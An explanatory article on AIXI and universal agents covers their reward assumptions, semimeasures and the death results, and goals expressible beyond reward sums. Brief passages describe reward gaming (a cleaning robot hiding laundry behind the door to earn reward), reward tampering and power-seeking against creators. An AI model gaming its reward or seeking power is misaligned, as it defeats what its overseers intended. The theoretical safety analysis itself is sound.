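# What AIXI and other universal agents assume about reward, and whether reward can be learned from the world

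## What is a universal agent, and where does reward enter its definition?

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker that starts with almost no assumptions about the world it acts in. It begins by considering every environment that a computer program could simulate, narrows these down through experience, and at each step takes the action with the best prospects under its remaining beliefs. AIXI is the standard example. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt is the fullest recent treatment.

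AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best way to act for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its surroundings. Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, uses all the programs that could have produced a string of data to predict how the string will continue. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) replaces the true probabilities that decision theory requires with Solomonoff's predictions. AIXI is incomputable, so it is a definition rather than a program that a machine could run exactly.

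Choosing the action with the "best prospects" requires a standard for what is best. In AIXI, that standard is the reward, a number the agent receives from outside at every step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat this as a limit on the theory, because it natively covers only decision-makers that maximise an external reward signal, not decision-makers in general.

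### The cycle of action and percept

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$ and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. For a robot, the action might be a limb movement and the observation a camera image. The history consists of all actions and percepts so far, and both the agent's next action and the environment's next percept may depend on any part of it.

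The environment is everything outside the agent, including a chess opponent, the weather, and the person who gives the rewards. Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, the standard mathematical abstraction of a computer. The agent writes actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on a tape that the agent reads. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot access.

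Reward breaks the symmetry between the agent and its environment. Hutter includes it because humans will eventually be the environment that the agent deals with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Shane Legg and Hutter give a longer justification in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Designers could build a goal into each agent, but then each agent would have only one. They could explain the goal in words, but then the agent would already need a good command of language. Legg and Hutter therefore add a channel with the simplest meaning they can find, which is how good the agent's current situation is.

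On their account, the agent's goal is fixed in a narrow sense and flexible in a broad one. The agent always maximises reward, much as a dog in training always wants the treat, but the environment determines what earns it. In each cycle of their Two Coins Game, someone tosses two coins, the player guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns \$1. With fair coins, guessing one head pays off half the time and guessing zero or two pays off a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess one every time. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.8, two heads come up 64% of the time, so the best guess becomes two. A player who keeps count of results and rewards can work this out without being told that the coins are biased.

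### Beliefs over programs

AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are programs. Each program $q$ takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, which include rewards. Before the agent has any experience, AIXI gives a program of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one thousandth and a 20-bit program with about one millionth. This weighting is a simplified form of the universal prior. It covers every computable environment and represents noisy environments as mixtures of deterministic ones.

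The preference for short programs is a formal version of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the intelligence-test problem of continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits all four numbers, but it gives 58, so only a prior preference for the simpler rule can separate the two. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program), and that choice matters a good deal.

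Learning is elimination. After each percept, every program that would have printed something else drops out, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. To turn the weights into probabilities, divide each by the total of those that remain:

$$w(q \mid \text{history}) = \frac{2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q' \text{ consistent with history}} 2^{-\ell(q')}}$$

This is ordinary Bayesian updating in the case where every hypothesis gives the data a probability of either one or zero.

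There is one complication. A program may print percepts for a hundred cycles and then stop, or run on forever without printing another. As Wyeth and Hutter point out, no algorithm can pick out the programs that yield proper probability distributions, so AIXI has to keep the defective ones in its mixture. Its probabilities may then sum to less than one, and the technical name for such an assignment is a semimeasure. Under ordinary probabilities, the chance that a sequence starts with $x$ equals the summed chances of all the ways it could go on by one more symbol. A semimeasure $\nu$ has to satisfy only

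$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_{a} \nu(xa),$$

where $xa$ is $x$ followed by the symbol $a$. The gap between the two sides is the semimeasure loss. Wyeth and Hutter give a small example with sequences of bits, in which "starts with 0" and "starts with 1" each have probability 1/4. The missing half is, on one reading, the chance that no bit ever arrives.

Martin and colleagues, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), interpret the loss in AIXI's beliefs as its estimate of the probability of its own death. Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), regard semimeasures as mainly a technical trick. In the standard definition of value, a percept that never arrives contributes no reward, and this can change what the agent prefers. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but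 with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If a reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$, always taking action 1 has a value of 1, while always taking action 2 has a value of only 2/3.

### The AIXI equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In cycle $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ cycles, AIXI takes the action

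$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the prior weight of program $q$.
- The condition under the last sum is a filter. $U$ is the universal machine, which runs $q$ on a sequence of actions, and a program counts only if its output matches the percepts on the right-hand side. Up to cycle $k-1$ those are the percepts that the agent really received, so this is where refuted programs drop out. From cycle $k$ on they are possible futures.
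- $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the total reward from now to the end of the agent's lifetime in one such future.
- Each $\sum_{o r}$ adds up over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each $\max$ picks the best action for a later cycle.
- $\arg\max_{a_k}$ returns the action that comes out highest once all of this is done.

The sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see each percept before choosing its next action, so it can plan actions that depend on earlier percepts. The formula omits the division that would turn weights into probabilities, because dividing every option by the same number does not change which is largest.

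The agent plans because it considers the sum of rewards over the whole future, not just the next reward. Hutter illustrates this with chess. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a won game, an agent that looks one move ahead has no basis for choosing its moves for most of the game. Even if it earned points for the pieces on the board, it would still play very badly.

Some versions replace the fixed lifetime with a discount factor $\gamma$ below one, which gives less weight to rewards further in the future. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) includes one in its statement of AIXI. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, $\gamma$ is 0.95, so a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as about 0.42, and the agent in effect plans about 20 steps ahead.

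Reward appears in the equation twice, as data in the filter and as the goal in the square brackets. To pass the filter, a program has to reproduce the rewards received so far as well as the observations, so the surviving programs amount to theories of what causes reward. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), makes the same point by defining an environment as dynamics plus a reward function, with AIXI uncertain about both. AIXI's most basic assumption about reward is the goal in the brackets, which no experience changes. AIXI can correct mistaken beliefs about which actions lead to reward, but it has no hypothesis under which reward is the wrong thing to want.

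### Two environments worked by hand

Suppose there are only two possible environment programs. Program $q_1$ is 2 bits long and has weight 1/4; program $q_2$ is 3 bits long and has weight 1/8. The agent can take action A or action B. If $q_1$ is the true environment, A gives reward 1 and B gives reward 0. If $q_2$ is the true environment, these rewards are reversed. The observations are blank, so reward is the only evidence of which program is the true environment.

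The weights add up to 3/8. Dividing by that total gives a belief of 2/3 in $q_1$ and 1/3 in $q_2$. The expected reward of A is then $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{2}{3}$, and that of B is $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}$. The agent takes A, and a single reward settles the matter:

| | Belief in $q_1$ | Belief in $q_2$ | Expected reward of A | Expected reward of B |
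|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before acting | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After A pays 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After A pays 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a lifetime of two cycles, the alternating sums and maxima start to matter. If the agent begins with A, it earns 2 in total under $q_1$. Under $q_2$ it earns 0, learns its mistake, switches to B and earns 1. The expected total is $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{5}{3}$. Beginning with B gives 4/3 by the same reasoning, so A is still the better start. An agent that had to commit to A twice in advance would also expect only 4/3. The chance to learn is therefore worth 1/3, and the equation includes this value without a separate instruction to explore.

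Real AIXI does this with infinitely many programs, and one reward seldom leaves a single survivor.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

According to Genewein and colleagues, no agent achieves a higher expected total reward than AIXI when reward is averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. This precise claim is narrower than those in Hutter's early papers, such as the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

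No agent can do well in every environment. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to "heaven", with reward 1 in every later cycle, and action 0 leads to "hell", with reward 0 in every later cycle. In the other, the actions have the opposite effects. An agent that does not know which environment it is in will end up in hell in one of them, whichever action it picks. Legg and Hutter make a similar point with a man who lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" over each. "Yes" wins the note every time until the thirteenth round, when the man shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have survived, but "Yes" was still the intelligent answer on the evidence available.

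AIXI is optimal by definition, because it is the policy that maximises this particular average, and the average is only as good as the prior. Leike and Hutter show that a prior can be very bad and still count as universal. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior that gives great weight to an environment which behaves normally while the agent follows that policy and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. An AIXI with this prior follows the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so falls close to zero, and following it never produces evidence against the prediction that deviating ends all reward. Leike and Hutter also show that an older result, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, is correct but trivial. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one, and in the class of all computable environments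 every policy meets this condition.

The same average also serves as a yardstick for other agents. The Legg-Hutter measure defines the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is a set of computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is $\pi$'s expected total reward in $\mu$. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which removes the need for a discount factor. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it collects much reward in one fairly complex environment and little in the simple ones, which have most of the weight in the measure. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) specifies that AIXI gets the maximum score provided that the agent and the measure use the same universal machine. Leike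 and Hutter prove that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the machines differ.

An agent's score on the measure depends on its behavior only through $V$, which is computed from reward alone. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that has a rich, complicated structure but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that understands all of that structure gets the same value there as one that does nothing.

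## What exactly does AIXI assume about reward?

AIXI assumes very little about its environment except that a program could simulate it, but its definition makes six assumptions about reward. Some are stated as conditions, and others are only implied by the notation. Each makes a step in the mathematics possible, and most require something to exist in the world where the agent operates.

### Something outside the agent issues a number at every step

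The AIXI equation adds up $r_k + \cdots + r_m$, so every cycle needs a value, including cycles in which nothing of interest happens. Hutter expects a nonzero reward only from time to time. In all other cycles the reward is 0, which counts as evidence just as a 1 does. There is no reward value for "no opinion". When Hutter restricts rewards to 0 and 1, the 0 means "bad" or "error", so the agent gets the same reward when its teacher is absent as when it makes an error.

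This assumption holds only if the source of rewards lasts as long as the agent. Hutter has in mind a lifetime of about $2^{32}$ cycles, or roughly 136 years at one cycle per second. A single person could not supply rewards for that long, so the source would have to be an institution or a machine.

### The number arrives labelled as reward, and the agent reads it without error

Each percept reaches the agent as a string of symbols, and Hutter treats the reward as a fixed function of that string. The equation needs this function because it scores futures that have not happened, so every percept that might arrive must have a defined reward. If an agent received only a camera image and had to judge from it how well it was doing, the equation would have no rewards to add up.

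In the world, this requires a dedicated channel and a decoder that always works. Within the formalism the agent cannot misread its reward. If a worn cable turns a 0 into a 1, the reward in that cycle is 1, because the reward is whatever arrives and the cable is part of the environment. An error can still occur between what a person meant to send and what reached the agent, but only the number that arrived appears in the equation. (An agent that can act on the cable itself raises the separate problem of reward tampering.)

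### Rewards are bounded and come from a fixed set

Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative and never exceed some maximum. He also assumes finite sets of actions and percepts and a finite lifetime. These conditions ensure that expected rewards exist and that some action is best. If rewards had no maximum, the $n$-th of infinitely many programs could have weight $2^{-n}$ and give a reward of $2^n$. Each program would then add 1 to the expected reward, making it infinite, and the agent could not rank two actions that both had infinite value.

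Hutter needs the ban on negative rewards for AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length. The ban also has a large effect on behavior, as the perilous environment below shows.

Whoever gives the rewards therefore needs a scale with a top and a bottom, fixed before the agent starts. Hutter suggests that for an agent as complex as a human being, the scale might contain only 0 and 1. A teacher who has already given the highest reward cannot signal in a single cycle that a later result was far better.

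### The goal is the discounted sum of rewards

Because rewards are added up, the value of a situation is the next reward plus the value of whatever situation follows, so the equation can be solved backwards from the end of the agent's life. The discount, or a finite lifetime, keeps the sum finite and helps ensure that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter give an example without discounting in which no best policy exists. The agent's only nonzero reward is $1 - 1/t$, received on the first step $t$ at which it takes action 1. Waiting one more step always earns a slightly larger reward, but waiting forever earns nothing. Genewein and colleagues add that no discount is uniquely correct for tasks without a fixed end, so somebody has to choose one.

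This assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The worth of a whole history therefore need not be the sum of the worth of its steps. Over a finite lifetime, the environment could give no reward until the last cycle and then give a single reward for the whole history, as in chess. The source of rewards would then have to store the entire history and evaluate it.

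The computer scientist Richard Sutton has proposed the "reward hypothesis", that maximising a sum of rewards captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Some theorems establish which preferences a sum of rewards can represent, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that these typically assume the future depends only on the current state, which need not be true in AIXI's environments.

### The rule behind the reward is computable and belongs to the environment

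AIXI's predictions are sure to converge on the truth only if the truth is among its hypotheses, each of which is a program. For this guarantee to hold, a program must be able to simulate whatever determines the reward, including a person's judgment if a person gives the rewards. A program could simulate a human judge if Turing machines can simulate every finite physical process, a view that Genewein and colleagues describe as widely accepted but disputed. The guarantee would not cover a second AIXI acting as the judge, because AIXI is incomputable.

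The reward rule is also part of the environment, on a work tape that the agent cannot read. The agent receives only the numbers that the rule produces. Designers could show the agent a written statement of the rule, but that text would be just another observation, useful only to the extent that it helped predict the numbers.

### Reward is the goal by definition

All claims about AIXI's optimality depend on this assumption, since "best policy" just means the policy with the highest expected reward. Nothing in the world could make the assumption false, but the reward may not match what the designers wanted.

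### Predicting reward and learning what to value

The phrase "learns reward" can mean two things. It can mean that an agent learns to predict the number it will receive as reward, which AIXI does. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as treating all computable reward functions as hypotheses and updating their probabilities with each observation. The phrase can also mean that an agent finds out what ought to be rewarded, which AIXI's definition does not cover.

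Suppose someone wants a tidy room and gives a cleaning robot a reward of 1 whenever the room looks tidy from the doorway. The robot's hypotheses might include two programs, one that predicts a reward of 1 if the whole room is tidy and another that predicts a 1 if the part visible from the doorway is tidy. If the robot pushes the laundry behind the door and receives a 1, the first program is ruled out because it predicted a 0. The second program will predict future rewards correctly, but the first was the one that matched what the owner wanted.

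Both programs are hypotheses about $r$, and the equation contains no other quantity that $r$ could be evidence of, so AIXI has not made a mistake about the owner's wishes here. To reason about what the owner wanted, an agent would need a separate variable $u$ for the true value of the room's condition, and hypotheses about how $r$ relates to $u$, such as "they agree unless the laundry is behind the door".

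AIXI may still learn an excellent model of the owner, because a program that simulates the owner's wishes, habits and blind spots could be the best available predictor of the rewards. AIXI would then in a sense know exactly what the owner wanted, but it would use that knowledge only to forecast $r$.

In the framework of Genewein and colleagues, the task is the reward function itself, so AIXI is not looking for a goal behind the reward signal. They write that the signal gives "partial information about the task". The agent does not yet know how much reward the function will give in situations it has not met. Whether the function rewards the right things is outside the problem.

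### The external utility oracle

Hutter introduces AIXI by remarking that, outside special cases, we know neither the environment an agent will operate in nor the utility function it should maximise. AIXI is supposed to solve both problems. It learns about the environment, starting from a prior over all programs. In place of the unknown utility function, it has an input channel for reward, and somebody else has to put the right numbers into it.

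Let $u(h)$ be the value that fully informed designers would place on a complete history $h$. AIXI maximises the expected value of $\sum_t r_t$. Its optimality carries over to the designers' aims if

$$\sum_t r_t = u(h)$$

for every history $h$ that the agent could bring about. It is not enough for the two sides to agree on the histories that the designers had in mind, because the agent chooses among all policies. If it can reliably reach one history that pays far more than it is worth, that may be the history it chooses.

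A source that satisfied this condition would be an external utility oracle, something outside the agent that always supplies the correct value of what has happened and uses no resources to do so. The values have to be correct because the agent has no other standard by which to correct them. Producing them has to use no resources because the equation subtracts nothing for that work. A real evaluator has to find out what happened, decide how good it was, and report the answer in time, and it may fail at any of these.

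How strong this assumption is depends on the task. In chess, the oracle is a short program that detects checkmate, so the assumption is nearly harmless. Nobody has such a program for an agent running a hospital, and people who know the work well would disagree about what it should compute.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) notes the same dependence. He writes that rewards are "necessarily given by some 'teacher'" who defines the tasks, so AIXI is not fully autonomous. He proposes instead an agent whose goal is to explore its world, which requires no teacher. Hutter would not dispute this description of AIXI, but he sees the dependence as the purpose of the reward channel. He adds that this one-way teaching does not stop the agent from becoming more intelligent than its environment. A teacher can therefore be much less capable than the agent, but the teacher's rewards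 still define success, even those given by mistake.

### Death and the range of rewards

In most of reinforcement learning, the field that studies agents trained by reward, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, because each policy's total changes by the same amount. An agent behaves the same whether its rewards range from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0.

The reward scale does matter for AIXI, because its beliefs are semimeasures, and *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* interprets their missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. An agent's policy only returns an action for a history that ends in a percept, so an agent that receives no percept can never act again.

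The paper proves that an agent which maximises value behaves as if death were a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 forever. The proof takes any environment with semimeasure loss and adds a "death percept", which arrives with exactly the missing probability and then repeats forever, so the probabilities sum to one. If the death percept has a reward of 0, it adds nothing to the value, so every policy has the same value as before. The reward of 0 for death was not chosen deliberately, but follows from defining value as a sum of rewards.

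Whether death's value of 0 is bad depends on the alternatives. The paper shows this for AI$\mu$, an agent that knows the true environment $\mu$ from the start. If rewards are never negative, such as rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and AI$\mu$ avoids any action that means certain death as long as some available action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, such as rewards between −1 and 0, death is the best possible outcome, and AI$\mu$ takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

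Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment lets us check this with numbers. Always taking the safe action 1 is worth 1 there. Action 2 pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction first, so an agent that always takes it is still there to collect its reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. The discount multiplies that reward by $2^{-t}$ again, which gives a value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2 = 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

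If we subtract 3 from every reward, the reward is −2 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. The same calculation then gives −2 for always taking action 1 and −1/3 for always taking action 2. The agent now prefers action 2, which is likely to end its life soon.

| | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| 3 subtracted from every reward | −2 | −1/3 | Action 2 |
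| 3 subtracted, and death pays −3 per step | −2 | −7/3 | Action 1 |

The last row shows that the reversal happens because subtracting 3 from every reward leaves the implicit reward for death at 0. If designers write death into the environment as an explicit state and lower its reward by 3 as well, action 1 is again better by 1/3.

Adding a constant $c$ to the rewards adds $c$ times a policy's expected discounted survival to its value. That survival is 1 for action 1 and 1/3 for action 2 in this example, so the shifted values are $1 + c$ and $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{c}{3}$, which are equal at $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. The agent is then indifferent between the actions, with rewards of 1/2 and 3/2. Subtracting more than 1/2 makes it prefer action 2, even if both rewards are still positive.

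*Death and Suicide* tentatively suggests that designers might use this as a tripwire against an agent that grew too capable. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. The paper concedes that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

### What AIXI comes to believe about its own death

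AI$\mu$ knows its environment, but AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying, and its estimate is systematically biased. Suppose AIXI starts by giving equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one is safe and the other kills it with probability 1/2 in each cycle. Each cycle it survives halves the weight of the deadly environment relative to the safe one, so after ten cycles the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the safe one. Only AIXI's death could be evidence for the deadly environment, and AIXI can never observe its own death.

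*Death and Suicide* proves that AIXI's estimated probability of death, for the actions it takes, goes to zero in the long run even if the true probability does not. Its beliefs about other actions may not change. For example, if an agent with positive rewards believes that stepping off a cliff would kill it, it never steps off, so it never gets evidence against the belief. The effect of the reward range should therefore fade for risks that AIXI keeps taking and surviving, but it can persist for actions it has never tried.

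These results depend on reading the missing probability (semimeasure loss) as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. They consider another reading, in which the agent does not know how the history continues and assumes the worst continuation that the set of possible rewards allows. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, and the two readings agree.

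But the perilous environment gives only rewards of 1 or 2. If these are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation gives 1 forever, which raises the value of always taking action 2 from 2/3 to 4/3. The agent then prefers action 2 even on the original scale. Adding 0 to the set of possible rewards would bring the value back to 2/3, although this environment never gives 0. On this reading, subtracting 3 from every possible reward lowers both values by 3, so the agent's preference stays the same. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance justifies such pessimism, so neither reading is clearly right.

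### Why the reward scale does not affect learning

One result seems to contradict this. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, concludes that a Bayesian agent's ability to learn does not depend on the choice of reward space. An agent that receives only rewards of 0 and 1 can learn as well as one whose rewards have a finer scale.

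Catt converts each reward, a number between 0 and 1, into a single bit. In one version, a reward of 0.7 becomes a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 with probability 0.3, which leaves the expected reward in that cycle unchanged. The chance that no percept arrives also stays the same. He then proves that a Bayesian mixture over binary-reward environments is "dominant", meaning that it assigns every history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the true environment assigns to it. The mixture's predictions therefore converge to the true ones.

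In this result, learning means becoming able to predict which percepts follow which actions. The theorem does not establish which of those percepts the agent will pursue. Subtracting 3 from every reward in the perilous environment makes nothing harder to predict, since each old reward corresponds to exactly one new reward. An agent with rewards of 1 and 2 and an agent with rewards of −2 and −1 would learn the same facts about action 2, including the chance that it ends the interaction, but they would make opposite choices. Catt's rewards also never fall below 0, so his setting excludes the negative rewards that make death attractive.

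Catt's thesis shows that values can change even when predictions remain good. Suppose the first reward is 0, 1/2 or 1, and determines whether the average reward in every later cycle is 1, 2/3 or 1/3. A single bit can only be 0 or 1, so at least two of the three first rewards must look the same to the agent, although they lead to different futures. Catt uses this example to prove that no conversion to single bits preserves exact values in every environment. Exact values are preserved for policies that ignore past rewards in environments where past rewards don't affect what happens next. These environments include many of the standard models in reinforcement learning. The thesis's abstract says that the choice of reward space has no effect on the agent's performance in the limit. The theorems about prediction don't support a claim that broad, and the perilous environment is a counterexample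 to it once negative rewards are allowed.

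## Can a universal agent have a goal other than the reward it receives?

In the AIXI equation, the goal is the sum of rewards in the square brackets. The rest of the equation would work just as well with a different quantity there. How much a designer gains by replacing the sum depends on which goals it can already express. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that such a sum can express any goal.

### What a sum of rewards can express

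*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, cannot express every task. In the paper's setup, a designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of the paths Bob might take, and each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

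Here is a simplified version of one of their examples. An agent visits two rooms in turn, each with a red button and a blue button, and the task is to press a different color in each room. A Markov reward has to pay for each press separately, say $x_R$ or $x_B$ in the first room and $y_R$ or $y_B$ in the second. But

$$(x_R + y_B) + (x_B + y_R) = (x_R + y_R) + (x_B + y_B).$$

The left side is the sum of the two good policies' values, and the right side is the sum of the two bad policies' values. Since the sums are equal, the good policies can't both have higher values than the bad ones, whatever the four numbers are.

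For a similar reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is exactly the set of best policies for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all policies that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. So if going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both best, then going north in some states and east in others is also best, even though it breaks the rule.

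Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a preference must be like for a Markov reward to represent it. They begin with preferences between gambles over histories. Four of their five conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard requirements for describing preferences by an expected utility:

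- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B in the same proportion with a third gamble C does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference, concerns time. Putting the same first step $t$ in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that

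$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front. The two-room task breaks the fifth condition. After a red press, "then blue" is better than "then red", and after a blue press it is worse. No factor that is zero or more can turn a preference around.

### Why the Markov limit does not bind AIXI

AIXI's rewards may depend on the whole history. In the two-room task, the environment can give no reward in the first room and a reward of 1 in the second if the colors differ.

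This works in general. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms already give a utility $u$ for every history, and that a history-dependent reward can then simply be the change in utility at each step:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

If each reward is the change in utility from one step to the next, the rewards add up to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. A fall in utility then produces a negative reward, which Hutter's definition forbids, but giving a single reward at the end of a finite lifetime avoids this. Bowling and colleagues warn that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute such a reward, because doing so can require a complete memory of the past. Although AIXI has that memory by definition, the source of its rewards may not.

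AIXI still cannot pursue some goals, because it maximises an expected value. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible, provided that the expected number of accidents stays below a limit. A fast policy that exceeds the limit ranks below a slow one that respects it. If a coin toss decides whether the taxi leaves the garage, the fast policy's expected accidents are halved. If that brings them under the limit, the fast policy ranks higher because it makes more trips. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals of this type can also violate continuity.

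AIXI also cannot have a goal for which every best policy is random. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which is never the only best policy under a Markov reward. The same limit applies when rewards depend on history, because an agent that maximises expected utility always has a best policy that is deterministic.

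A sum of history-dependent rewards can already express a very wide range of goals. An agent with a utility function calculates its own reward, whereas AIXI receives it from outside. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a reward that the agent can compute from its own observations from one that an outside observer supplies, perhaps using information the agent never sees. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference over ways of behaving. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different utility functions express the same goal if they produce the same ranking. On that view, moving the calculation inside the agent need not change the goal.

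### Utility-based AIXI

The simplest version replaces the sum of rewards with a function $u$ of the complete history. Writing $e$ for a percept, which no longer needs to contain a reward, the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} u(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_m e_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The agent's beliefs and planning are the same as before. A cleaning robot's utility might be the number of cycles in which its camera image shows a clear floor. The robot doesn't need to be sent rewards, but someone has to write the test for a clear floor before it starts.

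By 2012, people were discussing universal agents with goals other than reward, and Wyeth and Hutter credit Alex Mennen, Bill Hibbard and Orseau with early proposals. Wyeth and Hutter study such agents partly for safety, because they consider it arguable that AIXI would seek power at the expense of its creators no matter what rewards the creators gave it.

Their definition also covers endless lifetimes and histories that stop. Let $\xi$ be the universal mixture of environments and $\pi$ a policy. Together they determine a probability distribution $P_{\xi^\pi}$ over all histories, finite and infinite, in which the probability that a history stops after $x$ is the semimeasure loss at $x$. The utility function gives a number, zero or more, to every one of these histories. Utility-based AIXI follows the policy

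$$\pi^{*} := \arg\max_\pi \int u \; dP_{\xi^\pi},$$

which is the policy with the highest expected utility.

For such a policy to exist, Wyeth and Hutter require $u$ to be continuous (a different condition from the continuity axiom). As more of an infinite history unfolds, the highest and lowest utilities still possible must both converge to the utility of that history. Discounted rewards meet this condition. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1 and the reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, the rewards after step 10 can change the total by at most about one thousandth.

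The earlier example without a best policy, in which the agent earns $1 - 1/t$ for first taking action 1 at step $t$, fails this condition. An agent that waits forever gets utility 0, but however long it has waited, it could still earn almost 1 by eventually taking action 1. The difference between the highest and lowest utilities still possible therefore never shrinks to 0.

Continuity guarantees that a goal has a best policy, but some discontinuous goals have one too. For example, let $u$ be 1 if the agent never breaks a certain vase in an endless life and 0 if it ever does. The vase could still break after any number of careful steps, so $u$ is not continuous, but leaving the vase alone may still be best. A designer could make the goal continuous by instead subtracting $2^{-t}$ for a break at step $t$, but the agent would then care less about the vase as time went on.

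### Histories that stop

A designer who writes $u$ has to choose the utility of a history that stops. If the semimeasure loss is a real chance of death, the designer can choose any value. Adding the same constant to the utility of every history, including those that stop, then doesn't change what the agent does, whereas adding a constant to AIXI's rewards can.

If the missing probability only reflects ignorance about how the history continues, it doesn't represent death, so death needs no value. Wyeth and Hutter then use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when some of the probability is missing. For each level of utility, the integral counts only the probability that the agent's beliefs definitely assign to reaching that level, and it adds these up across all levels.

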